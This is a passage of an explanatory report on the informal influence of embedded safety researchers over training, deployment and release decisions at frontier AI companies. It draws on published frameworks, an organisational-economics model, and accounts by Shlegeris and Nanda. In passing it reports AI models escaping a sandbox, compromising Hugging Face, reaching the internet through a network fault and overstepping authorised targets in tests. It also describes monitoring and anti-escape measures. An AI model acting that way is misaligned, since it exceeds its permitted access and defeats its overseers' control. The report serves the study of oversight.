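# Informal influence of safety researchers on decisions at frontier AI companies

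## Who decides at a frontier AI company and where safety researchers sit

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three employ embedded safety researchers, whose job is to study and reduce the risks of the company's own models. Some test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Others look for signs that it pursues goals its developers never intended, or build systems to monitor its behavior. These researchers are often the first to learn what a model can do, but other people mostly decide whether to train it, use it inside the company or release it.

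"Embedded" has recently also come to describe outside assessors who work on site at a company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of November 2026, introduced four organisations that examine the company's models this way (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce). These assessors answer to their own employers, whereas an embedded safety researcher is paid by the company and could lose a career there.

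Formal authority is the recognised right to make or veto a decision. Informal influence is an effect on a decision by someone without that right. A chief scientist who postpones a training run uses formal authority, while a researcher who persuades the chief scientist to postpone it has informal influence. That influence remains informal even if the researcher sits on an official committee, as long as the chief scientist is free to ignore the committee's advice. Much safety work at these companies goes through committees, templates and scheduled reviews, which can make safety researchers seem to have more power than they do.

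### One model, from pretraining to release

OpenAI has published enough about its procedures for an outsider to follow a model through them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a safety review before the model moves from one to the next. Research includes two different kinds of training, pretraining and reinforcement learning, and treating them separately makes four stages.

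Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data, is expensive, and someone has to approve it before there is a model to test. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a study of how much work these companies delegate to AI agents, counts this approval as a "go/no-go" decision, along with approval of internal and external deployment. It finds that the companies have delegated such decisions least. The decisions still fall to senior people, namely chief executives, chief scientists, safety and security committees, and Responsible Scaling Officers (Anthropic's title for the executive who oversees its safety policy).

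At this point, safety staff can mainly supply forecasts. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's published policy linking measured capabilities to required safeguards, gives forecasts a limited role. If forecasts and threat models (detailed accounts of how a capability could lead to harm) point to a severe risk during development, the company will pick a checkpoint, a saved intermediate version of the model, and test it. Safety staff can then examine the model partway through training, but the policy does not let them stop the run from starting.

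The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the company gives the model tasks and rewards it for succeeding. A set of tasks together with its scoring is called an RL environment. At this stage the model writes and runs code, so it can do harm well before release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reports that in July 2026, during testing, OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain them) and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

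Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a procedure OpenAI introduced afterwards for staff to pause a model's activity. Automated monitors track what the model does, and OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the first sign of trouble. Alerts that indicate a likely breach of a critical security boundary go to safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The rule covers all RL training and evaluation with tools for models at least as capable as Sol, the model before Astra. Since August 7, 2026, when OpenAI concluded that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, the rule has also covered all use of Astra with tools.

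This is the closest OpenAI's published procedures come to letting safety staff block work, and doubt is enough to stop it. But they can use this power only after an alert, and only on the activity that triggered it, and they share it with the research teams whose work they would be stopping. In September, a model in training exploited a fault in the network's address system to reach the live internet, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a human responder was reading the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the company's November post. Pausing the one run was plainly within the responders' authority, but an 11-day stop across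 the company's most capable models looks like a decision for management.

Executives also spoke that way about the broader August hold. In Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not continue their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, however long that took. Although her title includes safety, Glaese is an executive, and a researcher two levels below her has no comparable say.

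Internal deployment is the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, whether or not it is later released. It raises the risk because OpenAI's employees may connect the model to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, as IT之家 also notes. A safety review has to come first. OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, and overseen by a committee of the board. This wording leaves it unclear which determinations the group sees. The 2025 framework is firmer on some points. It covers agents that only staff will use if they mark a substantial increase in capability, and it requires safeguards against misalignment before a model with "High" cyber capability is used internally on a large scale.

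At this stage, safety staff supply evidence about how models behave, but they see little of that behaviour directly. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's voluntary reports that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week and that people read about 50 of them. A safety researcher who objects to an internal deployment therefore relies mostly on what other models have escalated.

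Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries, and that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to describe how they have used a model. Neither text specifies what information about internal deployments a company must disclose. A staff dispute over internal use can therefore stay hidden from outsiders more easily than a dispute over a release.

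Release, making a model available to people outside the company, has the most elaborate procedure. At OpenAI it runs as follows under the 2025 framework:

1. Staff run automated tests on the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group reads the report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" that it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent. The group can also ask for deeper tests.
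3. Staff set out the planned protections, and how well they work, in a Safeguards Report.
4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes other conditions.
5. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation. The Safety and Security Committee of the board oversees these decisions.

So the Safety Advisory Group cannot block a release, and OpenAI writes that the group will strive to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The group does have the final say on threat models and, in ambiguous cases, on whether the framework covers a model. The second power is important because a model outside the framework does not need either report.

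An embedded researcher usually helps run the tests and draft the reports. A committee of "leaders" from across the company sits between that work and the person who can act on a worrying result. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an account of the first version of the framework, reports that the chief executive, who received the committee's advice, also appointed its members for year-long terms. Any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the committee's recommendation, within limits for sensitive material, and may report a suspected violation.

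### What three companies have put in writing

As far as the public record shows, the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is still in force, and leadership decides on the group's advice. OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which, Axios noted, dates back to 2023, but it does not appear to have published a replacement by mid-November. On September 1, in *Path to Astra*, the company still applied the framework and linked to its announcement of the April 2025 version when it declared Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in that version that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical.

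OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* does not change who decides on deployment. It explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, and refers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for the governance of deployment. When OpenAI (2026) published the new document in May, it called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach. The new document lists who may propose changes to it: the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of Safety Systems and of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department then runs the process. Two heads of safety teams can therefore propose changes, but the researchers who work for them have to go through someone on the list.

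A safety department's place in the company can matter as much as what its staff are authorized to sign off on. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety department under Glaese. According to *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, chief research officer Mark Chen presented the merger as a way to give safety engineering an earlier say in model development, product design and launch decisions. It may do that, but it could equally make objections easier to settle quietly, because safety staff now work under an executive who is also responsible for research.

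Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July 8, centres on Risk Reports and sets rules for their contents, publication and external review. Safety staff contribute to these reports, which give the company's reasons for going ahead, so their work can support a decision to continue as well as a decision to stop. In August 2026, for instance, Anthropic used a 186-page report to argue that it had no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards set out in the report.

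Anthropic's board of directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve some of these Risk Reports. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, this applies when Anthropic goes ahead partly because the marginal risk is small. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already there, for example from competitors' models. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect part of its board. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, also lets the trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and gives it approval over the choice of reviewers. Directors, trustees and outsiders carry out these new checks, so embedded researchers gain only indirectly, in that more people with real power now have a reason to read what they write.

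Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and in a 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* it committed to keeping the post. This is unusual. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored 75% for having a dedicated executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail.

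Google DeepMind's decision structure is the hardest of the three to determine. Stelling and colleagues single out four companies for having a risk officer or something close to one, and DeepMind is not among them. They also find that, in general, it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Pistillo and colleagues report that senior staff make go/no-go decisions across the industry, but they do not break this down by company. This lack of detail gives outsiders less to hold DeepMind to, but it does not show that its researchers have less influence than their peers elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues also warn that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice, and their scores predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

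### How many safety staff there are

Olson's Bloomberg column of March 18, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), gave "a rough estimate" of staffing and suggested that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. The figures that circulate from the column come from a short second-hand summary, Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which reports about 373 people working full-time on safety out of more than 11,000 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. Mentat says that Olson's method is undisclosed and that a "safety" role is undefined. The count depends heavily on whether it includes policy staff or the people who deal with abusive users.

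The companies behind this average also differ widely. Mentat gives roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers and the total use the same definition, which is doubtful, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them. A count of full-time staff excludes people who do safety work for part of the week. The share may also have changed since, because OpenAI was reportedly planning to nearly double its workforce during 2026.

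The 3.4% figure is best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even if the true share were three times as high, safety researchers would make up only about a tenth of the staff, too few to carry an employee vote. But these companies don't decide on releases by vote, and five people who run the test a release depends on may well have more influence than fifty others.

### Four questions for judging a case

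If safety researchers rarely hold the decision, one has to find their influence in what happens after they speak up, and this is easy to get wrong. Four questions help:

1. Was the objection recorded before the decision?
2. Did the objector hold formal authority?
3. Did the outcome change?
4. What else could explain the change?

The first guards against hindsight, since after a bad outcome many people remember having warned of it. The second separates informal influence from the ordinary use of a right to decide. The third needs a broad definition of "outcome", because a company may keep the launch date but still add a safeguard or restrict access. The fourth is the easiest to leave out of accounts of such disputes.

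A hypothetical case shows why it matters. A company plans to release a model on June 1. On May 20, a researcher with no veto writes to the head of product that the model explains how to make a toxic gas if the user frames the request as fiction, and asks for a delay. The company releases the model on June 15. The first three questions all have favorable answers, but those answers don't establish that the memo caused the two-week delay.

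The same dates fit three explanations of the delay. The servers for the launch could have been unavailable until June 12, so the release would have slipped even without the memo. Or the head of product could have read the same test results in a routine report on May 19 and already made her decision, in which case the results led to both the memo and the delay. Safety staff would still have had influence through the test, but the objection would have added nothing. Or the memo could have persuaded her.

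Telling them apart requires evidence of why the decision was made. If a May 21 message postponed the launch "until the fiction problem is fixed" when the servers were ready, that would be strong evidence that the memo influenced the decision. A launch on June 15 with the problem untouched would be strong evidence against this. Outsiders rarely see such messages, so the fourth question will remain at least partly open in most real cases.

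The questions can also miss some influence. A manager who expects an objection may change the plan before anyone writes one, leaving no record or visible change of course. This probably happens most often with researchers whom managers trust. Public accounts of these companies focus more on open quarrels, so they will tend to understate what these researchers achieve.

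## How expertise and trust give influence without a vote

An executive who trusts a safety researcher may take the researcher's advice without checking it. The executive still signs off, but the researcher has in effect made the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call this effective control "real authority" and use a small mathematical model to study when a subordinate gets it from a superior who could overrule him at any time. They had boards, division managers and ministries in mind, but the model applies fairly well to a researcher who advises an executive on the risks of an AI system.

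### What the leader knows and what the adviser knows

The model has two people, a leader with formal authority and an adviser without it. They can carry out one of several projects, or none. The projects look identical until somebody studies them. One suits the leader best, one suits the adviser best, and some are bad enough that neither person would choose a project without knowing which is which. The leader learns what all the projects are worth with probability E, and the adviser with probability e. Learning takes effort, so neither probability reaches 1.

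A leader who knows the answer picks the project she likes best and has no need of the adviser. If only the adviser knows, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because otherwise she would have to guess. His proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that she doesn't know multiplied by the chance that he does. For a well-informed adviser with e = 0.8, the possibilities work out like this:

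| | E = 0.3 | E = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| The leader decides from her own knowledge | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| The adviser's proposal prevails | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Neither of them knows | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The adviser knows the same amount in both columns, but he loses more than half his influence because the leader has done her own reading. In the full model he would lose even more. His reward for finding out shrinks with (1 − E), the chance that she will need him, so he studies less as she studies more.

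An informed leader may choose the project that the adviser was about to propose. Under the model, this isn't influence, because she would have chosen it without him. The same is true of the head of product in the earlier hypothetical if she had already decided on a delay.

### Why their aims have to overlap

Aghion and Tirole use α for how far the leader's and adviser's aims overlap. If the leader's favourite project is worth B to her, she can expect αB from the adviser's favourite. Her overall expected payoff, before accounting for her own effort, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. With B = 100, E = 0.3 and e = 0.8, this is 80.4 when α is 0.9 and 35.6 when α is 0.1.

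The overlap, α, also determines how much she checks. Each extra percentage point of E is worth (1 − αe)B/100 to her, which is 0.28 if α is 0.9 and 0.92 if α is 0.1. A leader who doubts that the adviser wants what she wants therefore gains over three times as much from checking, and the more she checks, the less often his proposal determines the decision.

In the basic version of Aghion and Tirole's model, the decision-maker still accepts the adviser's proposal whenever she is uninformed, because the model assumes that his favourite project never harms her. Without that assumption, she needs a minimum of trust in him. Suppose advice that serves her aims is worth 100 to her, and advice that serves only his leaves her 50 worse off. Following him blindly is then worthwhile only if the chance that their aims coincide is above one third. An executive has little reason to follow a researcher, however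 much he knows, if she thinks he would ask for a delay whatever the tests showed.

Evidence can make up for some missing trust. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the other person can verify without effort, from soft information, which is only a suggestion. A prompt that gets a model to explain how to make a toxic gas is close to hard information, since an executive can type it in herself. A researcher's sense that a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested remains soft information until someone tests it in an experiment.

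An adviser may also keep quiet if his interests overlap little with the leader's. In one extension of the model, he can share early findings that make the leader's own investigation easier. He gains from sharing them only if her favourite project would serve him well enough to make up for the control he gives up, so an adviser who distrusts the leader does better to say little. Safety researchers, however, often want executives to see alarming results, so the model's prediction probably applies best to preliminary findings that a researcher expects management to explain away.

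Stakes also matter, because a leader has more reason to investigate when B is larger, so she looks hardest at the decisions worth most to her. Aghion and Tirole add that a superior may want a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, because this encourages them to take initiative on the rest. But a leader with too many projects or too little time approves what she hasn't studied. Still, one would expect a safety researcher to have the most influence over matters such as which tests to run, and the least over whether to release the flagship model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which makes the final decision on threat models but not on release, fits this pattern.

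### When a launch is already on the calendar

Aghion and Tirole's model fits a release badly in one respect. They assume that if neither person knows anything, no project goes ahead and both get a payoff of zero. But when a company has set a launch date, the launch happens unless someone objects and wins. They don't discuss this case, so what follows is an inference from their assumptions.

In the left-hand column, the chance that neither person knows is 0.14. If the company shortens the testing period and e falls from 0.8 to 0.4, that chance rises to 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. In the original model, this would mean a great deal of inaction, but when a launch is scheduled, in 42% of cases the company releases something that nobody in a position to object has understood.

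The adviser's ignorance is therefore a greater disadvantage here than in the model. A researcher who has found a serious fault can argue for a delay, but one who has not had enough time to test has no evidence to present, though that may be an equally good reason to wait. Shortening the time for tests weakens safety staff without anyone overruling them. A rule that makes waiting the default brings the company closer to the situation Aghion and Tirole describe. OpenAI's alert procedure does this for some of its training, because doubt is enough to pause a run.

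### What inside information is worth

Working at a company also gives a researcher knowledge that outsiders lack. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026), written with Anders, Buck Shlegeris gives a numerical estimate of this advantage. Shlegeris is at Redwood Research, an organisation that works on keeping AI systems under control even if they have harmful aims.

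Shlegeris estimated that taking a job at a frontier AI company and seeing what its employees see would be as useful to him as knowing now everything he would otherwise know 2.5 months from now. He counted only information that helps to make AI go well. He calls the figure a median guess and says he isn't very sure of it. The company staff he asked informally had a similar median view, but he would like someone to run a proper survey.

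Shlegeris often talks to researchers at these companies and hears the rumours, so he would learn less from the job than most people would. An academic without such friends should expect to learn more.

He reached the figure by going through three areas of knowledge. He thinks insiders' most important advantage is in safety work itself, meaning how companies train models to behave, what goes wrong and how they fix it. Very little is public, for example, about how they train a model's character or combine safety training with reinforcement learning for capability. Insiders can also judge which colleagues are trustworthy and how people react to evidence of misalignment.

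Shlegeris ranks early knowledge of what models can do second. OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept the work behind o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months. He thinks competition has since shortened such delays. Anthropic published test results for Mythos a month after its staff began using it, even though it had not released the model when he wrote. He ranks algorithms and architecture last, because few of the secrets there have mattered for safety and most of them became public.

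Shlegeris estimates that a technical employee closes more than half the gap in knowledge between an outside researcher and the chief executive. This helps to explain why an executive would sooner ask a staff researcher than a professor, but not why she would defer to either of them. Authority depends on how the employee compares with the boss, and a chief executive can see the same private information and, by this estimate, still knows more. She more likely defers because the researcher has had more time to study the question, perhaps spending three weeks on a test that she will read about for ten minutes.

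Shlegeris expects the advantage to shrink while companies release models quickly. If one company pulls far ahead because its AI systems speed up its own research, he expects the advantage to grow, perhaps a lot. The leader would have less need to release anything, and far more progress would happen in two months. Outside critics would then know least when advice was most needed, and staff would be almost the only people able to give it.

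### Neel Nanda's account of Google DeepMind

Neel Nanda gave the fullest first-hand description of how this kind of influence works in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Nanda runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to explain models' behaviour from their internal workings. He framed much of what he said as lessons about large organisations in general and didn't describe any particular release decision.

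His first lesson was that a company of more than about a thousand people has no single decision maker. Executives delegate, and different people protect different things, such as speed, cost or reliability. These people are busy and rely on advisers. A decision goes to more senior people only if it is important or enough people disagree about it. This mostly helps someone without a vote, because there are many people to persuade and most of them aren't the chief executive. Aghion and Tirole are more cautious about a subordinate with several superiors. He may be able to play them off against each other, but if each has a veto, more people can stop him.

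Nanda initially assumed that if a safety measure made money, someone would already be doing it, and that if it didn't, nobody would allow it. He now thinks this is badly wrong, and says that companies are "not efficient markets internally". Hardly anyone has the job of looking across the whole company for things worth doing, least of all for safety. Machine learning engineers also tend to fix the problems in front of them and distrust predictions about later ones. As a result, some measures that nobody would oppose won't happen, or won't happen for a long time, unless a safety team does the work.

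Getting a safety technique into a product is much harder than getting permission to study it. Nanda lists four things that the people in charge of a frontier model want to know about it:

- Does it solve a problem they care about?
- Does it damage anything else? A monitor meant to catch cybercrime has to stay quiet on ordinary traffic, which academic papers often don't check.
- What does it cost to run? Extra training data is nearly free, while running a second large model on every query is very expensive.
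- How hard is it to build in?

Nanda thinks people often forget the last of these. Anthropic once altered a version of Claude's internal activity so that it kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge, and he imagines a "Golden Rule Gemini" in which someone has turned up the concept of being ethical in the same way. This would take very little extra computation, but it would have to happen in the middle of code that engineers have tuned for speed and that many other teams use. Each of those teams would want to know whether the change might break their work. A separate classifier that only reads the model's finished text would meet much less resistance.

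Nanda looks for techniques that other people want for their own reasons. One of his examples is monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, to catch it cheating on tasks. Product teams want this because a model that cheats is a worse product. Once the monitor exists, a safety team can ask for it to check for deception too. That is a far smaller request than asking for a new system, and smaller still if the safety team has written the code and only needs someone to accept it.

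He also recommends becoming a neutral technical adviser whom decision makers trust, which includes telling them when a fear is exaggerated. In the model, a researcher who sometimes says that a risk is small shows that his advice depends on the evidence, so his warnings carry more weight. Nanda says his manager, Rohin Shah, has been very influential at DeepMind largely in this way.

Nanda's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised a sceptical view that he attributed to Beth Barnes, a guest earlier that year. As Wiblin described it, many technical people join these companies hoping to affect large decisions, but that requires talking to everyone and building agreement, which is a different skill from the research they spend their days on. Nanda saw some truth in this. He replied that most people who improve safety at DeepMind don't do any of that persuading. He said a few senior people, including Shah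 and Anca Dragan, deal with the rest of the company, and the others give them what they need, such as a technique that works, a way to lower its cost, or proof that it has no bad side effects.

If Nanda is right, a junior researcher's influence depends heavily on who leads the safety team, and could drop sharply if that person left. His account is hard to check because he is describing his own colleagues on a public podcast and doesn't describe in detail any decision that would have gone differently without them. His closest example is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which set off an early warning for help with cyberattacks in DeepMind's tests. He says this created a lot of energy for developing protections. But a written threshold also played a part, so trust and persuasion can't fully explain that response.

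### Ten people with a small budget

Nanda works at a company with an established safety team and leaders who listen to it. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) considers a much worse case, a company in a great hurry that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment seriously. He asks what the ten employees who do take it seriously could still get done.

Shlegeris thinks the group of ten could gather concrete evidence of risk, put in safety measures that make it harder for an AI system to escape or do damage, and work on a model that people could more safely rely on. They would have little political capital and would have to be less trouble to keep than to fire. Their measures would therefore have to be cheap and demand almost nothing of anyone else. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the group having 3% of the company's computing budget, and he expects the company to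 remove any technique that slows another team down. The ten could make things as complicated as they like within their own team.

He believes that ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially on these terms. Many more people outside the company worry about the same risks, and they could develop techniques for the ten to bring in.

In the discussion below *Ten people on the inside*, Rohin Shah, the manager whom Nanda praises, wrote that his biggest objection was that there are "approximately zero useful things" that don't make someone's work harder. He said that even getting information means bothering people. He allowed a partial exception for reviewing records of the company's internal AI use after the fact, which would inconvenience people only a little and might turn up things the company wanted to know anyway. Another participant replied that Shah was generalizing too much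 from Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most.

They also disagreed about the budget. Ryan Greenblatt, who had developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, reasoned that ten people out of a thousand researchers would get about 1% by headcount, and more if their projects had several justifications. Shah also started from 1% but lowered it to 0.3%, a tenth of Shlegeris's 3%, because such a group wouldn't normally use much computing power and the company would value its work less than other work. He still thought the group could do useful safety work with that. Another commenter pointed out that 3% would be an enormous sum to spend on a subject the company didn't care about.

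Several people doubted that the ten would be the right people. Shah expected little from ten safety researchers picked at random, and Greenblatt's side conceded that some of the group would need a level of political skill that is uncommon among such researchers. One commenter warned that the company might stop teams from sharing information, so that the ten couldn't inspect the risky work. Shah thought this could happen without a deliberate policy, because information spreads poorly by default in any fast-moving organisation of a thousand people or more. The commenter also feared that managers would conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause trouble, and would stop hiring them. A company could also restrict its most advanced work to a small trusted group that excludes the ten.

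The objections narrow the proposal but don't refute it. The after-the-fact review that Shah accepts is a real safety measure, and nobody in the discussion argued that having no such people would work as well as having ten. But everything on the list requires little of the company, and the ten couldn't get a launch delayed by a month. The model predicts a similar pattern, because a leader checks advice least when she has the least to lose.

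In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris writes that he is "less into this theory of change" than he was and more interested in getting companies to make larger sacrifices for safety. He still considers it reasonably likely that a few insiders with techniques that require little sacrifice will be an important source of safety. But he worries that taking the company's point of view for so long has made him think too much about what people with weak influence can do. He was writing from outside the companies, and employees who take that point of view every day presumably run a greater risk of doing the same.

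### Whether closeness changes the researcher more than the company

Some critics think a safety researcher who joins a frontier AI company will usually end up serving it. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argues that managers can order employees to do work they never signed up for, and that long hours among colleagues on the same pay make it hard to think clearly about safety. It adds that the company cites its safety research when it recruits idealistic engineers, lobbies politicians and sells to consumers, a practice critics call safety-washing.

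In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser who shares in the profits gains real authority because he works harder to find good projects and the leader sees less need to check on him. If his share is large enough, he gives up his own favourite project and always recommends the leader's. Aghion and Tirole call this aligned incentives, and it would be good for most businesses. If the same happened to a safety researcher who held company shares, executives would listen to him more, but he would tell them fewer things they didn't already want to hear.

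It is unclear how much working at an AI company changes safety researchers' views, because nobody seems to have measured those views before and after they joined. Shlegeris reports in his post on inside information that some employees he knows have moderately changed their minds about misalignment after seeing how companies train models and deal with problems, while others say that what they learned made no great difference. A moderate change could be drift or a sensible response to better information. Safety researchers can also influence their colleagues, since an engineer who has lunch every day with someone worried about AI risk may start to take it more seriously.

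The evidence for selection is better. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people there had been working on artificial general intelligence safety and that only about 16 remained by that August. He described people "individually giving up". Such departures can make a safety team more agreeable even if nobody who stays changes their mind. The usual argument for joining or staying is that less worried people would otherwise take those jobs. Shlegeris says in the discussion of his essay that he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills.

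People who stay may also learn what not to write. WIRED's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* cites four people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms. Tom Cunningham, an economist, left in September 2025, and according to these sources, his parting message described a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's de facto advocacy arm. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025). Cunningham then joined METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, according to Gizmodo. His OpenAI team studied jobs and growth, so the case is only indirect evidence of what safety researchers face, but they too need the company's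 permission to publish.

Objecting may also carry a personal risk. Tech Brew (2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had fired a safety executive, Ryan Beiermeister, in early January over alleged sexual discrimination, which she denies. She had recently opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about its safeguards against child exploitation. The account doesn't establish a connection between her objections and her firing, but her former colleagues can't be sure either way, and that uncertainty alone could make some of them more careful about objecting.

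Self-censorship of this kind makes influence hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, but warn that the count misleads if subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. If management never overrules a safety team, it may trust the team completely, or the team may have stopped asking for anything difficult. Internal drafts could help distinguish the two, since a team that had given up would have weakened or removed objections before they reached an executive.

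Safety-washing can occur even if every researcher stays independent, because it depends on how the company uses their work. In one scenario Shlegeris describes, a company under pressure from employees who haven't thought hard about safety does whatever calms them with the least effort, which can end up as safety theatre. Employees who are hard to replace and know exactly what to ask for can bargain for something better. But in the discussion of Shlegeris's essay, a former OpenAI employee wrote that many of the policies he and other safety people had pushed for were mostly for show, useful as signals of commitment.

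Defenders of working inside AI companies have a fair answer to part of this criticism. Research on whether models might secretly scheme against their developers sounds strange to most customers and politicians, and a company that only wanted goodwill could get it more easily in other ways. The company would also keep its talking point if these researchers left, because much of the ordinary work of making models follow instructions can pass for safety research. This answer is weaker for recruitment, since the engineers a company hopes to attract may be impressed by research on scheming.

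Nanda goes further and rejects the idea that safety work becomes suspect when it helps the product. He argues that a safe model does what people want, so good safety work will usually make it more useful. His test is whether the work helps safety more than it helps general capability. He thinks commercial pressure alone would lead a company to fix each problem in a hurry, usually by adding training data, and he doesn't expect that to work against a model that deceives. His argument justifies much of what safety teams do, but a company could also use it as a respectable reason to fund only the safety work that makes money. One way to check for this is to follow a technique after the company announces it, and see whether it runs on the models that customers and staff actually use and whether it keeps running once it costs the company money.

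## Decisions about when to release a model

Based on Aghion and Tirole's model, safety researchers probably have the least influence over the release of a flagship model. Releases are a reasonable place to check this because outsiders can see what came out and when, and companies sometimes explain their decisions after a launch goes badly or doesn't happen.

### From a test result to a launch

A safety finding usually starts as a test result. After its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. In its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reported a rate of 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra.

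Someone then has to decide what such a number means. A rate of 48% on a test designed to tempt the model may mean very little trouble in ordinary use, or a lot if millions of people give the model tasks it can't finish. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has thresholds for dangerous capabilities such as cyberattacks, but the company doesn't seem to have published a cutoff for overstepping. Without one, whoever interprets the score has considerable influence over the release.

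The researcher who ran a safety test may never meet the executive who decides when to release the model, so a team leader has to choose which results to raise and how strongly. By then, others at the company may have set a launch date, booked a venue and told customers what to expect.

Leadership can ship a model, restrict it, delay it or cancel it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI paused some of the development of GPT-6 Astra over its hacking abilities, and a White House official said the company had told the administration that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra came out 27 days later. The release timing had been unclear beforehand, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay.

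Fortune (2026) reported two days before the launch that OpenAI would also limit the release. A small set of organisations got the model first, and OpenAI planned to open it to all paying ChatGPT users within days. The restrictions on what Astra would do were more lasting, and OpenAI wrote in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions.

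How easily a company can undo a model's release also affects the decision to release it. When OpenAI postponed its first downloadable model in years for more safety work, Sam Altman said that "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back", as quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. (Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model.) If a model runs on the company's own servers, the company can replace it overnight, which makes it easier for an executive to release it despite a vague doubt and see what happens.

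### GPT-4o, May 2024

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first major opportunity to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to the *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the rules at the time allowed OpenAI to deploy a model only if it scored "medium" or below for severe risks with safeguards in place.

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressured to speed through the tests to meet a May launch date set by the company's leaders. The story cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and testers then squeezed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from staff.

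A member of the preparedness team, also anonymous, gave the Post a more favourable account of the same week. He had realised that time would be short, and in April he spoke with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested.

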